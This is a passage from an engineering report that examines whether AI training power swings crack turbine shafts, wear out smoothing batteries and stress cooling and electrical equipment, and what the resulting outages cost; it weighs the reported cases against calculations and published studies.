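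The pulse at 0.40 hertz was one of several patterns in about a year of data from the same connection, starting in June 2024. The data center pulsed at 0.7 hertz only in its first summer, and the 0.40-hertz pattern appeared almost a year after the site began operating. The most common frequency was 0.2 hertz. These frequencies correspond to cycles of about 1.4, 2.5 and 5 seconds, all within the range that Choukse and colleagues found at the racks. This match suggests that AI training caused the pulses, but Mishra and colleagues did not identify the computing work responsible.

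The record supports Miller's account of the timing of the swings but not their size. A swing of 10 to 15 MW is 10 to 15% of the data center's rating, while she spoke of half. The difference may come from how much of the site one job occupied. If a job uses 20 to 30% of a 100 MW site and its demand repeatedly falls by half, the site's demand swings by 10 to 15 MW. For a 1 GW site's demand to swing by half in the same way, one job, or several running in step, would have to occupy nearly all of it. That is possible, but no public recording from the grid side shows it.

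### Why are there so few public recordings?

Data center owners rarely disclose how their demand varies because they consider this information commercially confidential, according to Meier and colleagues. Utilities and grid operators often lack timely and detailed information on how large loads ramp, ESIG (2026) states in the introduction to the same series of reports. In a question-and-answer session published by the North American SynchroPhasor Initiative (NASPI, 2026), one participant asked for real recordings of AI training. Another replied that very few public recordings came from actual facilities rather than test rigs.

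Utilities can make their own recordings, as Dominion did. The usual instruments are phasor measurement units, which produce synchrophasor data. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), found that these units track slow oscillations very well but cannot accurately represent faster ones. Dominion's analysis used 30 readings a second, or one every 33 milliseconds, which is ample for a 2.5-second cycle but too coarse to measure the height of a 50-millisecond peak.

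Testing Baglino's figure would require the site's design capacity and a much faster recording, taken at the point of interconnection while one job occupied most of the site. The equipment exists, since the fault recorders at Dominion's substations sample 4,800 times a second before filtering reduces the data to the slower rate used in the analysis.

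## How can the swings crack turbines and break engines?

A rotating steel shaft carries power from a turbine or engine to its generator. When a data center's demand swings, the shaft twists and untwists slightly, and after enough repetitions a crack can form and grow. This process has broken shafts at power stations. It is much less certain that AI training caused the cracked turbines and broken cranks that Malik reported.

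### From a power swing to a crack

Torque is turning force. Arritt, Prescott and Chitic-Foldi (2026), in *Data Center Load Fluctuations and Impact on Generation*, a presentation from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), relate it to power:

torque = power ÷ (2π × revolutions per second)

Suppose one turbine supplies all 100 MW in the example, and its generator turns 60 times a second. The torque is about 265,000 newton-meters at 100 MW and half that at 50 MW. Swinging between the two is like hanging a 13.5-metric-ton weight on a one-meter lever and removing it once every 2.5 seconds.

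The swing reaches the shaft in steps:

1. The GPUs pause, and the generator supplies less current. The magnetic force that resists its rotation weakens almost at once.
2. The turbine keeps pushing nearly as hard as before, because its fuel or steam supply takes longer to change.
3. The generator speeds up slightly ahead of the turbine. The shaft between them partly untwists, overshoots and starts to vibrate.
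4. The GPUs resume, and the same thing happens in the opposite direction.

This twisting back and forth is torsional vibration. Hossain, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Limiting the Impact of AI Data Centers on Fatigue Life*, calculate the stress at the surface of a shaft section as:

stress = shear stiffness of the steel × shaft radius × angle of twist ÷ length of the section

Repeated stress can crack metal even if a single load of the same size would do no harm, a process called fatigue. A crack usually starts at a flaw or where the shaft changes shape, such as a groove or a bolt hole, because stress concentrates there. Each cycle lengthens the crack a little until the remaining metal can no longer carry the load.

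Laboratories measure fatigue by flexing samples of steel at various stresses and counting the cycles until they break. Below a certain stress, the endurance limit, practically no damage accumulates. A working shaft has less margin than an unloaded sample because it also carries a steady load. Hossain and colleagues use a standard rule, the Goodman line, to allow for this:

(alternating stress ÷ endurance limit) + (steady stress ÷ breaking strength) ≤ 1

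For example, if the steady load uses a fifth of the steel's breaking strength, the alternating stress must stay below four fifths of the endurance limit. The 100 MW example reaches a million cycles in a month, and a 20 hertz vibration does so in 14 hours.

### Why a small ripple can do more harm than a large swing

The generator and the stages of a turbine behave like heavy discs joined by stiff springs. If something twists the shaft briefly and lets go, the discs vibrate against one another at their own natural frequencies. With two discs, there is one such frequency:

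natural frequency = (1 ÷ 2π) × √(shaft stiffness × (1 ÷ J₁ + 1 ÷ J₂))

J₁ and J₂ measure how strongly each disc resists a change in its speed. A real turbine has more than two discs, so it has several natural frequencies. Choukse and colleagues place them between 7 hertz and well over 100 hertz, above the main 0.2 to 3 hertz band of the training swings.

A power swing at a natural frequency adds a little energy to the vibration in every cycle, so the twisting can become much larger than the swing itself would suggest. Arritt and colleagues calculated the effect for two large generators, each with a power swing equal to 4% of its rating:

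| Generator | Frequency of the swing | Highest torque from the swing, as a share of rated torque |
|---|---|---|
| 892 MVA thermal unit | 15.7 hertz (natural frequency) | 104% |
| 892 MVA thermal unit | 6 hertz | 4% |
| 1,500 MVA nuclear unit | 15.8 hertz (natural frequency) | 48% |
| 1,500 MVA nuclear unit | 6 hertz | 4% |

(Generators are usually rated in megavolt-amperes, or MVA, and the rating is close to the output in megawatts.) A swing at a natural frequency therefore puts 26 times as much torque on the thermal unit's shaft as an equally large swing at 6 hertz.

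The multiple depends on damping, meaning how quickly the vibration dies away. When Arritt and colleagues assumed damping of 1%, the 104% fell to 64%. They warn that manufacturers often document damping poorly, which makes firm limits hard to set.

*DC-TORQ* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Dartmouth College and the New England grid operator, used shaft data from three real generating units in a standard model of a 39-node grid. It calculated how far a data center's demand could swing before any shaft exceeded a chosen torque limit. At most frequencies between 15 and 35 hertz, demand could swing by hundreds or thousands of megawatts, but at 22.39 hertz it could swing by only 1.17 megawatts. Damping was 0.003 to 0.2%, much less than the 1% in EPRI's milder case.

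That sensitivity is confined to very narrow frequency bands. The vibration at 22.39 hertz also took about 20 seconds to reach full size, so a ripple that drifts in frequency would do much less damage than a steady one. Training steps vary somewhat in length, which probably offers some protection.

The slow swing in the 100 MW example contains components fast enough to matter, but they are small. Because the swing spends equal time at high and low power, its components appear only at odd multiples of 0.40 hertz, and the one at the nth multiple has an amplitude of 31.8 ÷ n MW. The ramp limit outside the racks weakens these faster components further. At 7.6 hertz, the 19th multiple, 1.3 MW remains if each change in power takes 50 milliseconds, or 1.6 MW if it takes 17 milliseconds. At 15.6 hertz, only 0.2 to 0.7 MW remains.

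Hossain and colleagues found that the two generators in their smallest test system could safely tolerate swings of only about 1% of their rating at the worst frequency. If the same proportion held for a 100 MW plant, its limit would be about 1 MW. The regular swing would exceed that limit only if the shaft had an unusually low natural frequency, very close to a multiple of the swing's frequency. A continuous ripple of 1 or 2 MW at exactly the shaft's natural frequency would be more dangerous. The faster fluctuations that Krajacic and colleagues describe are in the right frequency range, but there is little public evidence of how large they are when they reach a generator.

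Hossain and colleagues also simulated twelve data centers on one grid. Each stayed within the limit that would have been safe for it alone, but together they subjected one generator to a swing of 55.6 MW, above a limit of 18.8 MW. The researchers calculated that fatigue would break the shaft. They had deliberately set part of the swing to 7.8 hertz, one of that generator's natural frequencies, so the result is a worst case. Tesla, which sells batteries that smooth power swings, paid for the research, and two of its engineers are co-authors.

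Electrical oscillations are known to break turbine shafts by exciting their natural frequencies. Shafts at the Mohave power station failed this way in 1970 and again in 1971, after an electrical resonance in a transmission line. The risk also depends on the type of machine. *Assessing Risks of Hydro-Generator Shaft Fatigue from Data Center Load Oscillations* (2026) simulated two hydroelectric units at Grand Coulee in Washington state with an AI load oscillating at their natural frequencies, and both stayed within safe fatigue limits. According to the paper, hydro units have an advantage because they have more torsional damping than steam and gas turbines.

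### Cracks from heat

Changing temperatures can crack a turbine even if its shaft never resonates. When demand falls, the controls cut the fuel and the gas flowing through the turbine cools. Thin parts such as blades and combustor walls cool and shrink faster than the thick parts beside them, so they pull against each other. When the fuel increases again, the stress reverses.

A pause of about a second is probably too short to change the temperature of most of the metal much. Longer drops, such as those after a failed training job, matter more. Meta's 16,000-GPU job stopped between eight and nine times a day. If a site's turbines had to follow every drop, they might go through as many heating cycles in a week as a plant that starts once a day does in two months.

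Siemens Energy's *Impact of AI workload and E Statcom as a mitigation measure* (2025) lists mechanical and thermal fatigue among the concerns about rapid load changes. The distinction matters in judging Malik's report because she did not say which part of any turbine had cracked. Cracks in the hot parts of gas turbines are a familiar maintenance problem even when demand is steady, but a cracked shaft would be far more unusual.

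### Why on-site generators suffer more than a large grid

When a few machines have to absorb the whole swing, their speed changes first. If a 100 MW plant stores four seconds' worth of its output, like the 1 GW site described earlier, losing 50 MW of load makes its frequency start to rise at (50 × 60) ÷ (2 × 4 × 100), or the same 3.75 hertz per second. At that rate, it would be 1.5 hertz too high after 0.4 seconds. Hossain and colleagues use 1.5 hertz as the limit for protecting turbine blades, which have natural frequencies and can vibrate dangerously at the wrong speed. If the turbine's controls didn't respond before the GPUs resumed, 1.25 seconds after the drop in load, the frequency would be 4.7 hertz too high. The controls would normally cut the fuel before then, but they would have to do so again in every cycle.

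The frequency of a large grid barely responds to the same change. The highest hourly demand on ERCOT's Texas grid is 85,544 MW, according to figures compiled by Bashir and colleagues. If similar turbines supplied all of it, a 50 MW drop in demand would initially raise the frequency by only about 0.004 hertz per second. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (You, Lou and Yang, 2026) found that, in a 140-node model of the northeastern US grid, swings in AI demand moved the frequency of the worst-affected generator by 0.015 hertz from peak to trough.

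The torque on each shaft differs just as much. In one case from Arritt and colleagues, a nuclear unit absorbs 57% of a nearby data center's 120 MW swing. That 69 MW is only 4.6% of the unit's rating. In the 100 MW example, an isolated plant absorbs a swing equal to half its rating.

Such a large swing might cause fatigue even without resonance. Away from the natural frequencies, Arritt and colleagues say, shaft torque rises and falls in proportion to power. The torque in the example would therefore vary by about 25% of its rated value above and below the midpoint. For their calculations, Tang and colleagues chose a limit of 0.1 "per unit", which normally means 10% of rated torque. Exceeding that limit does not prove that a particular shaft would crack, but it does show that an isolated plant has to be checked for slow swings as well as for resonance.

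Spare turbines reduce the strain. If 200 MW of turbines share the 100 MW load, each absorbs a swing of 25% of its rating instead of 50%, and frequency changes half as fast. However, a developer rushing to build may have few spare turbines.

Generators on the public grid can also be at risk, because one that is electrically close to a data center can take a large share of its power swings. In a small test system, Hossain and colleagues calculated that one generator would absorb 80% of a data center's swing when the data center was at one location and 28% when it was at another. Field evidence is more reassuring so far, since the power plant nearest to Dominion's pulsing data center showed no significant response.

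### What load steps can turbines and engines accept?

Engineers have long had rules for sudden changes in load, but wrote them mainly for occasional events. According to an IEEE working group report cited by Hossain and colleagues, a switching event on the grid is safe for a turbine's fatigue life if the generator's output changes by less than 50% of its rating. The output change in the example is right at that limit.

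The IEEE treats events in quick succession as a separate problem. Torsional vibrations typically take 4 to 30 seconds to shrink to about a third of their original size. In the example, the next change in demand arrives after 1.25 seconds, when 73 to 96% of the vibration remains. Depending on its timing, the new jolt may add to the remaining vibration or partly cancel it.

The usual standard for piston engines is ISO 8528. Its classes, G1 to G3, describe how an engine and generator should cope with a sudden increase in load, Chaaban, Hart and De Simone explain in *AI Data Centers Time to Power*, a white paper from the turbine maker GE Vernova. The engine has to produce more torque quickly, then bring its speed back within set limits. That requires more fuel and higher cylinder pressure, which pushes harder on the pistons and cranks. An engine can pass such a test comfortably and still be unsuited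 to a million load steps a month.

The standard doesn't cover aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted from aircraft engines and popular at data centers. Data Center Frontier's *Aeroderivative Turbines Move to the Center of AI Data Center Power Strategy* argues that these machines largely keep the agility of aircraft engines, which are designed for demanding use and rapid load changes. That agility should help them follow demand, but it is weak evidence of how long their shafts, couplings and gears will last.

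GE Vernova has a commercial interest in presenting its turbines as suitable for data centers, but Chaaban and colleagues use batteries, supercapacitors and other electronic equipment to handle the fast swings, while the turbine supplies most of the power. They warn that torsional vibration can fatigue shafts, wear couplings and damage gear teeth, and in severe cases cause failure. Many small gas turbines need gears because they spin too fast to drive a generator directly.

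Arritt and colleagues list loads such as data centers among the conditions that standard mechanical design does not consider, and they know of no design standards for the new risks. Buyers may struggle to get a detailed analysis with a new unit because demand for turbines is so high. Giffin (2025) says that when a plant is built or started up, manufacturers don't usually supply the data needed to model a shaft. An operator may therefore have no way of knowing which frequencies to avoid.

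### The cases in Memphis, the UK and elsewhere

The best-known allegation, that turbines cracked at Colossus in Memphis, comes from a single unnamed person, and SpaceX did not respond to questions. The same person told Malik that batteries were installed to reduce the strain on the turbines. Malik does not say how many turbines cracked, who made them or when the damage appeared.

Public information about the site makes the claim plausible. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Nvidia-powered Colossus supercomputer faces pollution allegations from under‐reported power generators* reports that Colossus could draw only 7 MW from the grid when it opened in July 2024, enough for 4% of its 100,000 GPUs. Mobile generators supplied the rest. Another Tom's Hardware article mentions early reports of 14 units of 2.5 MW each and later complaints from residents about more than 35 turbines. The computing researcher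 Glenn Lockwood lists at least one larger unit, rated at 16 MW. Power swings should do the most harm in these conditions, where many small machines with little grid power behind them supply GPUs that can all work on one job.

The UK claim comes from a named source, GeoPura's chief executive Andrew Cunningham, but includes even less detail. The article describes the sites only as much smaller data centers. A small site is not necessarily safer, because the risk depends on the size of the swing relative to the machines that absorb it.

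Several people reported broken cranks on small gas engines, which gives this claim more sources than the other two. However, Malik named none of them and identified no engine model or site, and they may have been describing the same few incidents. Piston engines have torsional vibration even under a steady load, because each cylinder delivers its force in a separate pulse. Designers tune the crankshaft and often fit a damper to cope with those pulses, but power swings add another source of vibration that they may not have considered.

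Nilanjan Ray Chaudhuri, the Penn State engineer who worked on the Tesla-funded study, told Investor's Business Daily that he has also heard of generator shafts snapping because of AI loads, including one on a machine of at least 50 MW. Chaudhuri knows the subject well, but this is hearsay. The article, quoted at length in skybrian's *AI data center turbines, backlogged for years, are suffering early deaths*, acknowledges that data on the problem are scarce.

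Malik also interviewed insurers but quoted none of them on broken machines. Their claims records might be the best evidence available, since insurers usually want to know why an expensive turbine failed before they pay for it.

### What else could have broken them?

Turbines and engines also crack at sites without GPUs. The mobile units at Colossus were supposed to be temporary. Running such machines continuously for months can wear them out early, particularly if the operator postpones inspections to keep the GPUs working. Frequent starts and stops repeatedly heat and cool the hot parts.

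Hurried installation is another possible cause. A turbine that is slightly out of line with its generator bends its shaft on every revolution, which at 60 revolutions a second is more than five million times a day. Connecting a generator to a live system when the two are out of step can jolt the shaft severely, and operators at a site with dozens of small units have many chances to make that mistake. For gas engines, other possible causes include misfiring, a worn damper and poor lubrication.

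When a turbine cracks, power swings may be only one of several causes. Arritt and colleagues describe a case in which operators of a 617 MW steam turbine noticed changes in its vibration and found cracks around the full circumference of a rotor. The cracks had started at small pits near impurities in the steel. Torsional vibration was the main cause of their growth, and poor alignment added to the stress. The repair took eight to ten months. Arritt and colleagues do not link the damage to a data center.

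A failure analysis at an AI site would have to start with the broken part. Fatigue usually leaves fine marks on the fracture surface as the crack advances, whereas a single overload leaves a rougher break. Hossain and colleagues note that pure twisting creates the most pulling stress along a spiral at 45 degrees to the shaft, so a crack that follows this line points to torsion. Cracks confined to the blades or combustor would suggest heat or blade vibration instead.

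Investigators would then need to measure the shaft's natural frequencies and compare them with a recording of the generator's power. Dominion's analysis used 30 readings a second, which would be too slow. Capturing a ripple at 55 hertz, the top of EPRI's range for torsional vibration between turbine and generator, requires more than 110 readings a second. Even a perfect match would not be enough, because the stress must also have exceeded the metal's endurance limit. Arritt and colleagues point out that measuring vibration can identify a resonance but cannot establish that limit without a good model of the machine.

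A service history covering running hours, starts, alignment checks, electrical faults and repairs would help separate power swings from the other causes. Any steadily loaded turbines used for comparison should be the same model and age and have had the same maintenance.

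## Why do batteries, cooling systems and electrical parts wear out early?

Operators can protect a turbine from power swings by putting a battery between it and the GPUs, but the battery then has to charge and discharge every few seconds. Malik reported that some batteries used to smooth power swings needed replacing within months or even weeks, citing the Uptime Institute and others who work with operators. She did not give the batteries' size or chemistry, which largely determine how long a battery lasts.

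### Why standby batteries cope badly with constant use

Many UPS batteries are lead-acid. When one discharges, the surface of its lead plates turns into lead sulfate. Recharging reverses the reaction, but each deep cycle loosens some of the material. If the battery stays partly charged for too long, it also grows hard crystals that no longer dissolve. A standby battery avoids most of this damage because it sits fully charged for months. Manufacturers can therefore use thin plates, which deliver a lot of power for a few minutes but don't survive many cycles.

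C&D Technologies' *Limited Warranty for Pure Lead Max Series* (2025) covers a lead-acid battery for eight years, but only in standby use. It excludes cycling and allows at most four discharges a year to a depth of 50% or more, including tests, or 32 over the eight years. The equipment maker Eaton says lead-acid UPS batteries last about 500 cycles and lithium-ion batteries last thousands.

In a lithium-ion battery, lithium ions move back and forth between two electrodes. The electrodes swell and shrink a little each time and eventually crack. A film also grows slowly on one of them and uses up lithium, and heat speeds up this growth. Charging too fast can also deposit metallic lithium, which permanently reduces the battery's capacity.

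Even a lithium-ion battery may be designed for rare use. According to Samsung SDI's *Lithium Ion Battery System for UPS* (2025), a 34.6 kWh cabinet can deliver 183.6 kW continuously but charge at only 67 amperes, or about 35 kW. That is enough after a power cut, when the battery can recharge slowly, but a battery that smooths power swings has to absorb energy about as fast as it releases it. Samsung SDI also tells owners to let the cabinet cool for at least 12 hours between full discharges at maximum power.

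### Do 12.6 million cycles a year wear a battery out?

Suppose the 100 MW example site uses its UPS batteries for smoothing, and they hold enough energy to run the site for five minutes, or 8.3 MWh. To keep the supply steady at 75 MW, they deliver 25 MW for 1.25 seconds and then absorb 25 MW for 1.25 seconds. The depth of each cycle is:

depth = (25 MW × 1.25 s) ÷ 8.3 MWh = about 0.1%

The batteries go through 34,560 of these cycles a day, or 12.6 million a year. If each counted as one of the 500 cycles in a lead-acid battery's life, the battery would be worn out in 21 minutes. Simply counting cycles is therefore useless, and engineers often add up the energy instead:

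equivalent full cycles = total energy discharged ÷ battery capacity

The batteries discharge 300 MWh a day, equivalent to 36 full cycles. At that rate, a battery that can handle 500 full cycles would last two weeks, and a lithium-ion battery that can handle 3,000 would last 12 weeks. These estimates closely match the reported replacement times, but they are based on the assumption that a thousand cycles of 0.1% do as much harm as one full cycle.

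Laboratory tests suggest that the shallow cycles do much less harm. In *Impact of micro-cycles on the lifetime of lithium-ion batteries*, Soto, Berrueta, Mateos and colleagues (2022) added tiny cycles to the normal charging and discharging of lithium-ion cells. Cells with added cycles of 0.5% lasted nearly 3,000 equivalent full cycles, while cells with only deep cycles lasted no more than 1,500. Both groups got through about the same number of deep cycles, so the tiny ones caused almost no extra ageing. But Soto and colleagues didn't test cells with tiny cycles alone, in the enormous numbers that smoothing requires.

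A common approximation shows how much depends on this:

cycles until worn out = full cycles until worn out × (1 ÷ depth)ᵏ

The exponent k describes how much gentler shallow cycles are. For the example's batteries, assuming a life of 3,000 full cycles:

| Exponent k | Life from cycling alone |
|---|---|
| 1 (only total energy matters) | 83 days |
| 1.5 | 7 years |
| 2 | 219 years |

No battery lasts 219 years, because batteries also age when idle. But the table shows that a modest change in one number makes the difference between a battery that fails within months and one that cycling barely affects. Engineers usually derive that number from much deeper cycles.

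*EasyRider*, the Stanford paper on smoothing power with a battery at each rack, has a similarly wide range. *EasyRider* estimates that a lithium-iron-phosphate battery would keep at least 80% of its capacity for about 60 years with one recorded H100 workload, and for about a decade with deeper, more frequent swings. These lifetimes come from an ageing model driven by the prototype's current, and the battery was deliberately oversized. It used less than 1% of its capacity, at an average rate of at most 0.26C. (At 1C, a battery would fill or empty in an hour.)

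The batteries in the 100 MW example work at 3C, more than 11 times that rate. Heat from electrical resistance rises with the square of the current, so a given cell would produce about 130 times as much heat. Samsung SDI's *LIB System for UPS* (2022) lists a resistance of 0.0733 ohms for a new 34.6 kWh cabinet. At 3C, or 201 amperes, the cabinet would produce about 3 kW of heat for as long as training continued. It would also spend half its time charging at three times its continuous limit. Doubling the number of cabinets would halve the current in each and cut the heat each produces to a quarter.

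### Restarts and hot rooms

A few deep cycles may do more damage than thousands of shallow ones. Suppose a training job fails and takes three minutes to restart, during which demand is 50 MW. A battery holding the supply at 75 MW would absorb 1.25 MWh, or 15% of its capacity. If k is 1.5, one such cycle does as much damage as 1,728 shallow ones. Thirty restarts a day would then age the battery more than the day's 34,560 shallow cycles. But an operator would probably let the supply ramp down slowly, which would spare the battery.

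*AI Data Center Duty Cycle Development*, a PNNL poster by Crawford, Hunyh and colleagues (2026), proposes battery tests that include the start and end of computing jobs. When a job ends, the battery has to absorb the surplus power until it reaches its charging limit.

Heat also shortens battery life, but it probably can't explain failures within weeks on its own. C&D Technologies halves its warranty for every 10°C that the average room temperature is above 25°C. At that rate, the room would have to average about 91°C to cut eight years to one month.

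Batteries can also cycle without the operator intending it. Vertiv's *Advanced UPS controls for AI workloads management* explains that batteries in some UPS units partly absorb fast load steps, and that these small discharges speed up ageing. Vertiv sells a control feature that prevents this by storing more energy in the UPS's capacitors. The tests by Soto and colleagues suggest that such discharges age lithium-ion cells less than Vertiv implies, but the tests don't cover lead-acid batteries.

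### How credible is the claim about early replacement?

There is an independent estimate of how hard smoothing batteries work. Gerber (2026), in *ESS in High-Density AI Infrastructure*, a presentation by the founder of Symphonic Energy, gives these figures for batteries in or beside server racks:

| Use of the battery | Equivalent full cycles a day | Over a 180-day training run |
|---|---|---|
| Backup during outages only | 0.04 | 7 |
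| Bridging checkpoints and stalls | 1.5 | 270 |
| Supporting racks while their power is reduced | 7.5 | 1,350 |
| Smoothing swings left over after capacitors | 30 | 5,400 |

Gerber warns that his estimates could be wrong, and says the real charging rates, depths of discharge and cell chemistries of the newest designs are unknown. Crawford and colleagues write that there are no public data for building a representative battery test for AI loads. NVIDIA's *Designing Production-Ready Battery Energy Storage Systems for AI Factories* says that few installations have run long enough to set performance benchmarks.

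An operator that uses a standby battery to smooth power demand may bear the risk itself, because the warranty may not cover that use. Vertiv (2024) covers its lithium-ion battery modules for ten years but excludes improper application and changes in operating use. Samsung SDI's manual excludes uses that the customer hasn't discussed with the company in advance. According to Eaton, Samsung may cancel a ten-year warranty, and LG Chem may shorten one, if the battery exceeds the manufacturer's cycle limit. These terms protect the manufacturer, so they are not forecasts of when a battery will fail.

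Some manufacturers now sell batteries for AI loads. In an announcement carried by Datacentre Solutions, one vendor says its nickel-zinc battery supports "millions of high-intensity cycles" and has a ten-year warranty. A battery in the 100 MW example would go through 126 million cycles in ten years, so the claim means little without knowing how deeply each cycle discharges the battery.

Batteries may need early replacement for reasons other than cycling. An NIH bulletin on UPS failures (2024) lists frequent cycling as a cause, but it also describes batteries overheating because somebody installed a larger UPS without improving the air conditioning. Gerber mentions a Virginia data center site that had four battery fires within a year. Its operator blamed a battery defect and announced it would replace the batteries.

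Lead-acid batteries and small, hot lithium-ion ones could plausibly need replacing within weeks, but that would be surprising for a large lithium-ion battery with good cooling and controls. Amber Villegas-Williamson, a consultant at the Uptime Institute, told Malik that the problem occurs in the Middle East, Africa, Europe and the US. Malik didn't report how many batteries had failed or how many were still working.

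### Cooling systems

Malik did not identify any damaged pumps, fans or chillers. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* and the papers from Vertiv and NVIDIA list transformers among the equipment that power swings affect, but not cooling systems. Operators may have maintenance records that show such damage. For now, the best way to test the claim is to look at how cooling systems work.

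Nearly all the electricity a GPU uses turns into heat, so its heat output follows its power demand. The water in a cooling system evens out the fast changes. Suppose the example site circulates 100 metric tons of water, and its chillers remove heat at a steady 75 MW. Each 1.25-second burst adds 31 megajoules more heat than the chillers remove, which warms the water by less than 0.1°C, a change a chiller would barely respond to.

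Slower changes could cause more wear. During a three-minute restart, the same chillers would cool the water by about 11°C if their output stayed the same, so they have to reduce it and increase it again soon afterwards. If this happens dozens of times a day, compressors may start and stop more often, and valves and bearings may wear faster.

Cooling systems can also fail without wearing out. An electronic drive controls the speed of a pump or fan by converting alternating current to direct current and back. Its capacitors store very little energy, so a voltage dip lasting a fraction of a second can make the drive shut down to protect itself. Such dips usually come from faults on the grid, but at a site isolated from the grid, a sudden jump in GPU demand might pull the voltage down.

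If heat removal stopped while the GPUs kept running at 100 MW, the water would warm by about 14°C a minute. Without circulation, the chips would overheat much sooner and have to slow down or shut off. The root cause of this malfunction would be an electrical disturbance and protective settings, not worn-out cooling equipment.

The chips heat and cool with every training step because they are small. If a cold plate keeps a GPU 30°C above the coolant at 1,000 W, the gap falls toward 9°C at 300 W. Silicon, solder and circuit boards expand by different amounts as they warm, so each temperature change strains the joints between them. In a pause of about a second, the temperature may not fall the full 21°C, and short, mild cycles give solder little time to deform. Switching a server off is probably harder on its joints. Malik's article reports no failures of this kind.

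### Transformers, breakers and connectors

Oracle rents out very large GPU clusters, so its account of electrical stress carries some weight. It describes swings of tens or even hundreds of megawatts that can stress transformers, UPS devices and power distribution units, and can trip protective equipment. It also says operators often limit GPU power until they are confident that a job won't cause trouble. However, it doesn't report that any of this equipment broke. (It does put the service life of the smoothing features in some newer Nvidia racks at one to two years.)

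Overheating is unlikely to explain transformer damage. Heat in the windings rises with the square of the current, so alternating between 100 and 50 MW produces 11% more heat than a steady 75 MW, but 37.5% less than a steady 100 MW. A transformer that can run at 100 MW all day should therefore stay cooler under these swings. Its oil and metal also take minutes to hours to warm up, which evens out temperature changes.

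Mechanical fatigue is not much more convincing. The magnetic force on a transformer's windings also rises with the square of the current, so it falls to a quarter when demand halves. But the force already pulses 120 times a second on a 60-hertz supply, or over 10 million times a day. Swings in demand add 34,560 slower changes a day. These might damage a loose winding, but a sound one has to survive the far greater forces of a short circuit.

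Breakers wear mainly when they open and close, so a varying current causes little wear to their contacts. A more likely problem is a nuisance trip, in which protective equipment disconnects a circuit that has no fault. Ordinary overload breakers tolerate brief peaks, but other protective devices respond to sudden changes in power, voltage or frequency. Vertiv warns that a steep load change can trigger a generator's protection and disconnect the data center.

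Wear is more plausible in connectors, because small metal parts heat and cool quickly. As they expand and contract, their surfaces can rub and oxidize, which raises their resistance. A 49.2 kW rack supplied at 48 volts draws about 1,000 amperes. At that current, a good joint with 10 microohms of resistance would produce 10 W of heat. If its resistance rose tenfold, it would produce 100 W, and the heat could loosen or oxidize it further. Vertiv cites laboratory tests and field observations of thermal and electrical stress on power supplies and distribution parts, but it sells equipment to reduce that stress.

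### Arc flash

Jennifer Scanlon, chief executive of UL Solutions, told Malik that cracks or wear could cause an arc flash and potentially damage AI chips. In an arc flash, current jumps through the air and turns it into an extremely hot, conducting gas, which can melt metal, burn people and throw out debris. Worn insulation or a loose connector can start an arc flash.

The energy an arc flash releases depends heavily on how quickly a fuse or breaker stops the current. In Samsung SDI's calculation for one battery cabinet, an arc carries about 3,900 amperes, but a fuse ends it after half a millisecond, so someone 18 inches away receives only 0.0053 calories of heat per square centimeter. The usual threshold for a second-degree burn is 1.2 calories per square centimeter, which the same arc would reach if it lasted 0.11 seconds. An operator who slows down protective devices to avoid nuisance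 trips could therefore make an arc flash more dangerous.

Mitsubishi Electric's *The Runaway Review* also notes growing concern about arc flash as battery systems' direct-current ratings rise. Direct-current arcs are harder to put out because direct current, unlike alternating current, doesn't fall to zero many times a second. Neither Mitsubishi Electric nor Scanlon identified an arc flash caused by power swings.

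| Component | How swings could harm it | Reported harm | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-acid batteries | Frequent discharge damages plates meant for standby use | Some smoothing batteries replaced within weeks or months, chemistry not given (Malik) | Moderate: warranty limits fit the claim, but there are no failure records |
| Lithium-ion batteries | High currents cause heat, and restarts cause deeper cycles | Same claim | Weak for large, cool batteries; more plausible for small, hot ones |
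| Pumps, fans and chillers | Frequent changes in output; drives shut down during voltage dips | Malfunction or early wear, with no case given (Malik) | Weak |
| Chips and solder joints | Repeated heating and cooling | None in Malik's article | Weak |
| Transformers | Changing heat and magnetic force | Stress, but no failures (Oracle) | Weak: calculations suggest little harm to sound units |
| Breakers and other protection | Steep load changes cause nuisance trips | Trips are possible (Oracle, Vertiv) | Moderate for trips, weak for wear |
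| Connectors | Expansion and rubbing raise resistance | Stress on distribution parts (Vertiv) | Weak: plausible, but no failure data |
| Any live part with worn insulation or a loose joint | A fault starts an arc flash | Possible damage to chips (Scanlon) | Weak: no incident identified |

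## What do failures and delays cost?

When a turbine cracks or a battery wears out early, the owner has to repair or replace it and may also lose income from GPUs that have no power. Jason Hoffman, chief strategy officer of the data center operator Switch, told Malik that the lost income is the larger cost. Her article doesn't give a dollar loss for any named site, so the cost can only be estimated.

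### Idle GPUs and broken parts

If 100,000 GPUs rent for $3 an hour each, they earn $5,000 a minute, or $7.2 million a day. Stopping them saves very little, because most of the owner's costs continue. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) puts the design load of a 100,000-GPU site at about 131 MW. If electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a minute at that load costs about $220, or 4% of the lost rent.

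Whether the lost rent exceeds the repair bill depends on how much spare equipment the site has. If ten turbines supply the 100 MW example site and one cracks, an operator without a spare has to switch off about 7,000 of its 70,000 GPUs and loses $15 million in rent during a 30-day repair. If the operator has a spare turbine, the GPUs keep running and the repair is nearly the whole cost. Similarly, when a battery wears out early, its replacement is nearly the whole cost if the operator can install it without stopping any work.

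Hoffman's argument therefore applies best to sites with little backup, which may include many built in a hurry. He was describing what would happen if essential equipment broke down, not a failure at Switch.

### Is "hundreds of thousands of dollars a minute" realistic?

Malik reported estimates of lost revenue ranging from thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars a minute. The lower end is easy to reach, since 20,000 GPUs at $3 an hour each earn $1,000 a minute. Earning $100,000 a minute at the same rate would take 2 million GPUs. Using Newkirk and colleagues' ratio of power to GPUs, those GPUs would need about 2.6 GW, as much as the whole campus planned in West Texas.

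The $3 rate is an assumption, and prices vary with the chip and contract length. Each extra dollar an hour adds about $1,670 a minute for 100,000 GPUs, so even at $10 an hour, that many GPUs would bring in less than $17,000 a minute. A company that sells its models' answers may earn more from a GPU than the rental price. The top of the range is therefore possible for a very large or unusually profitable site, but far too high for a typical one.

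A company that trains its own models on its own GPUs doesn't lose rental income, but its chips still lose value while they sit idle. If each GPU and its share of the server cost $30,000 and last five years, 100,000 of them together lose about $1,100 in value a minute. The company also finishes its model later, which may matter more but is harder to price.

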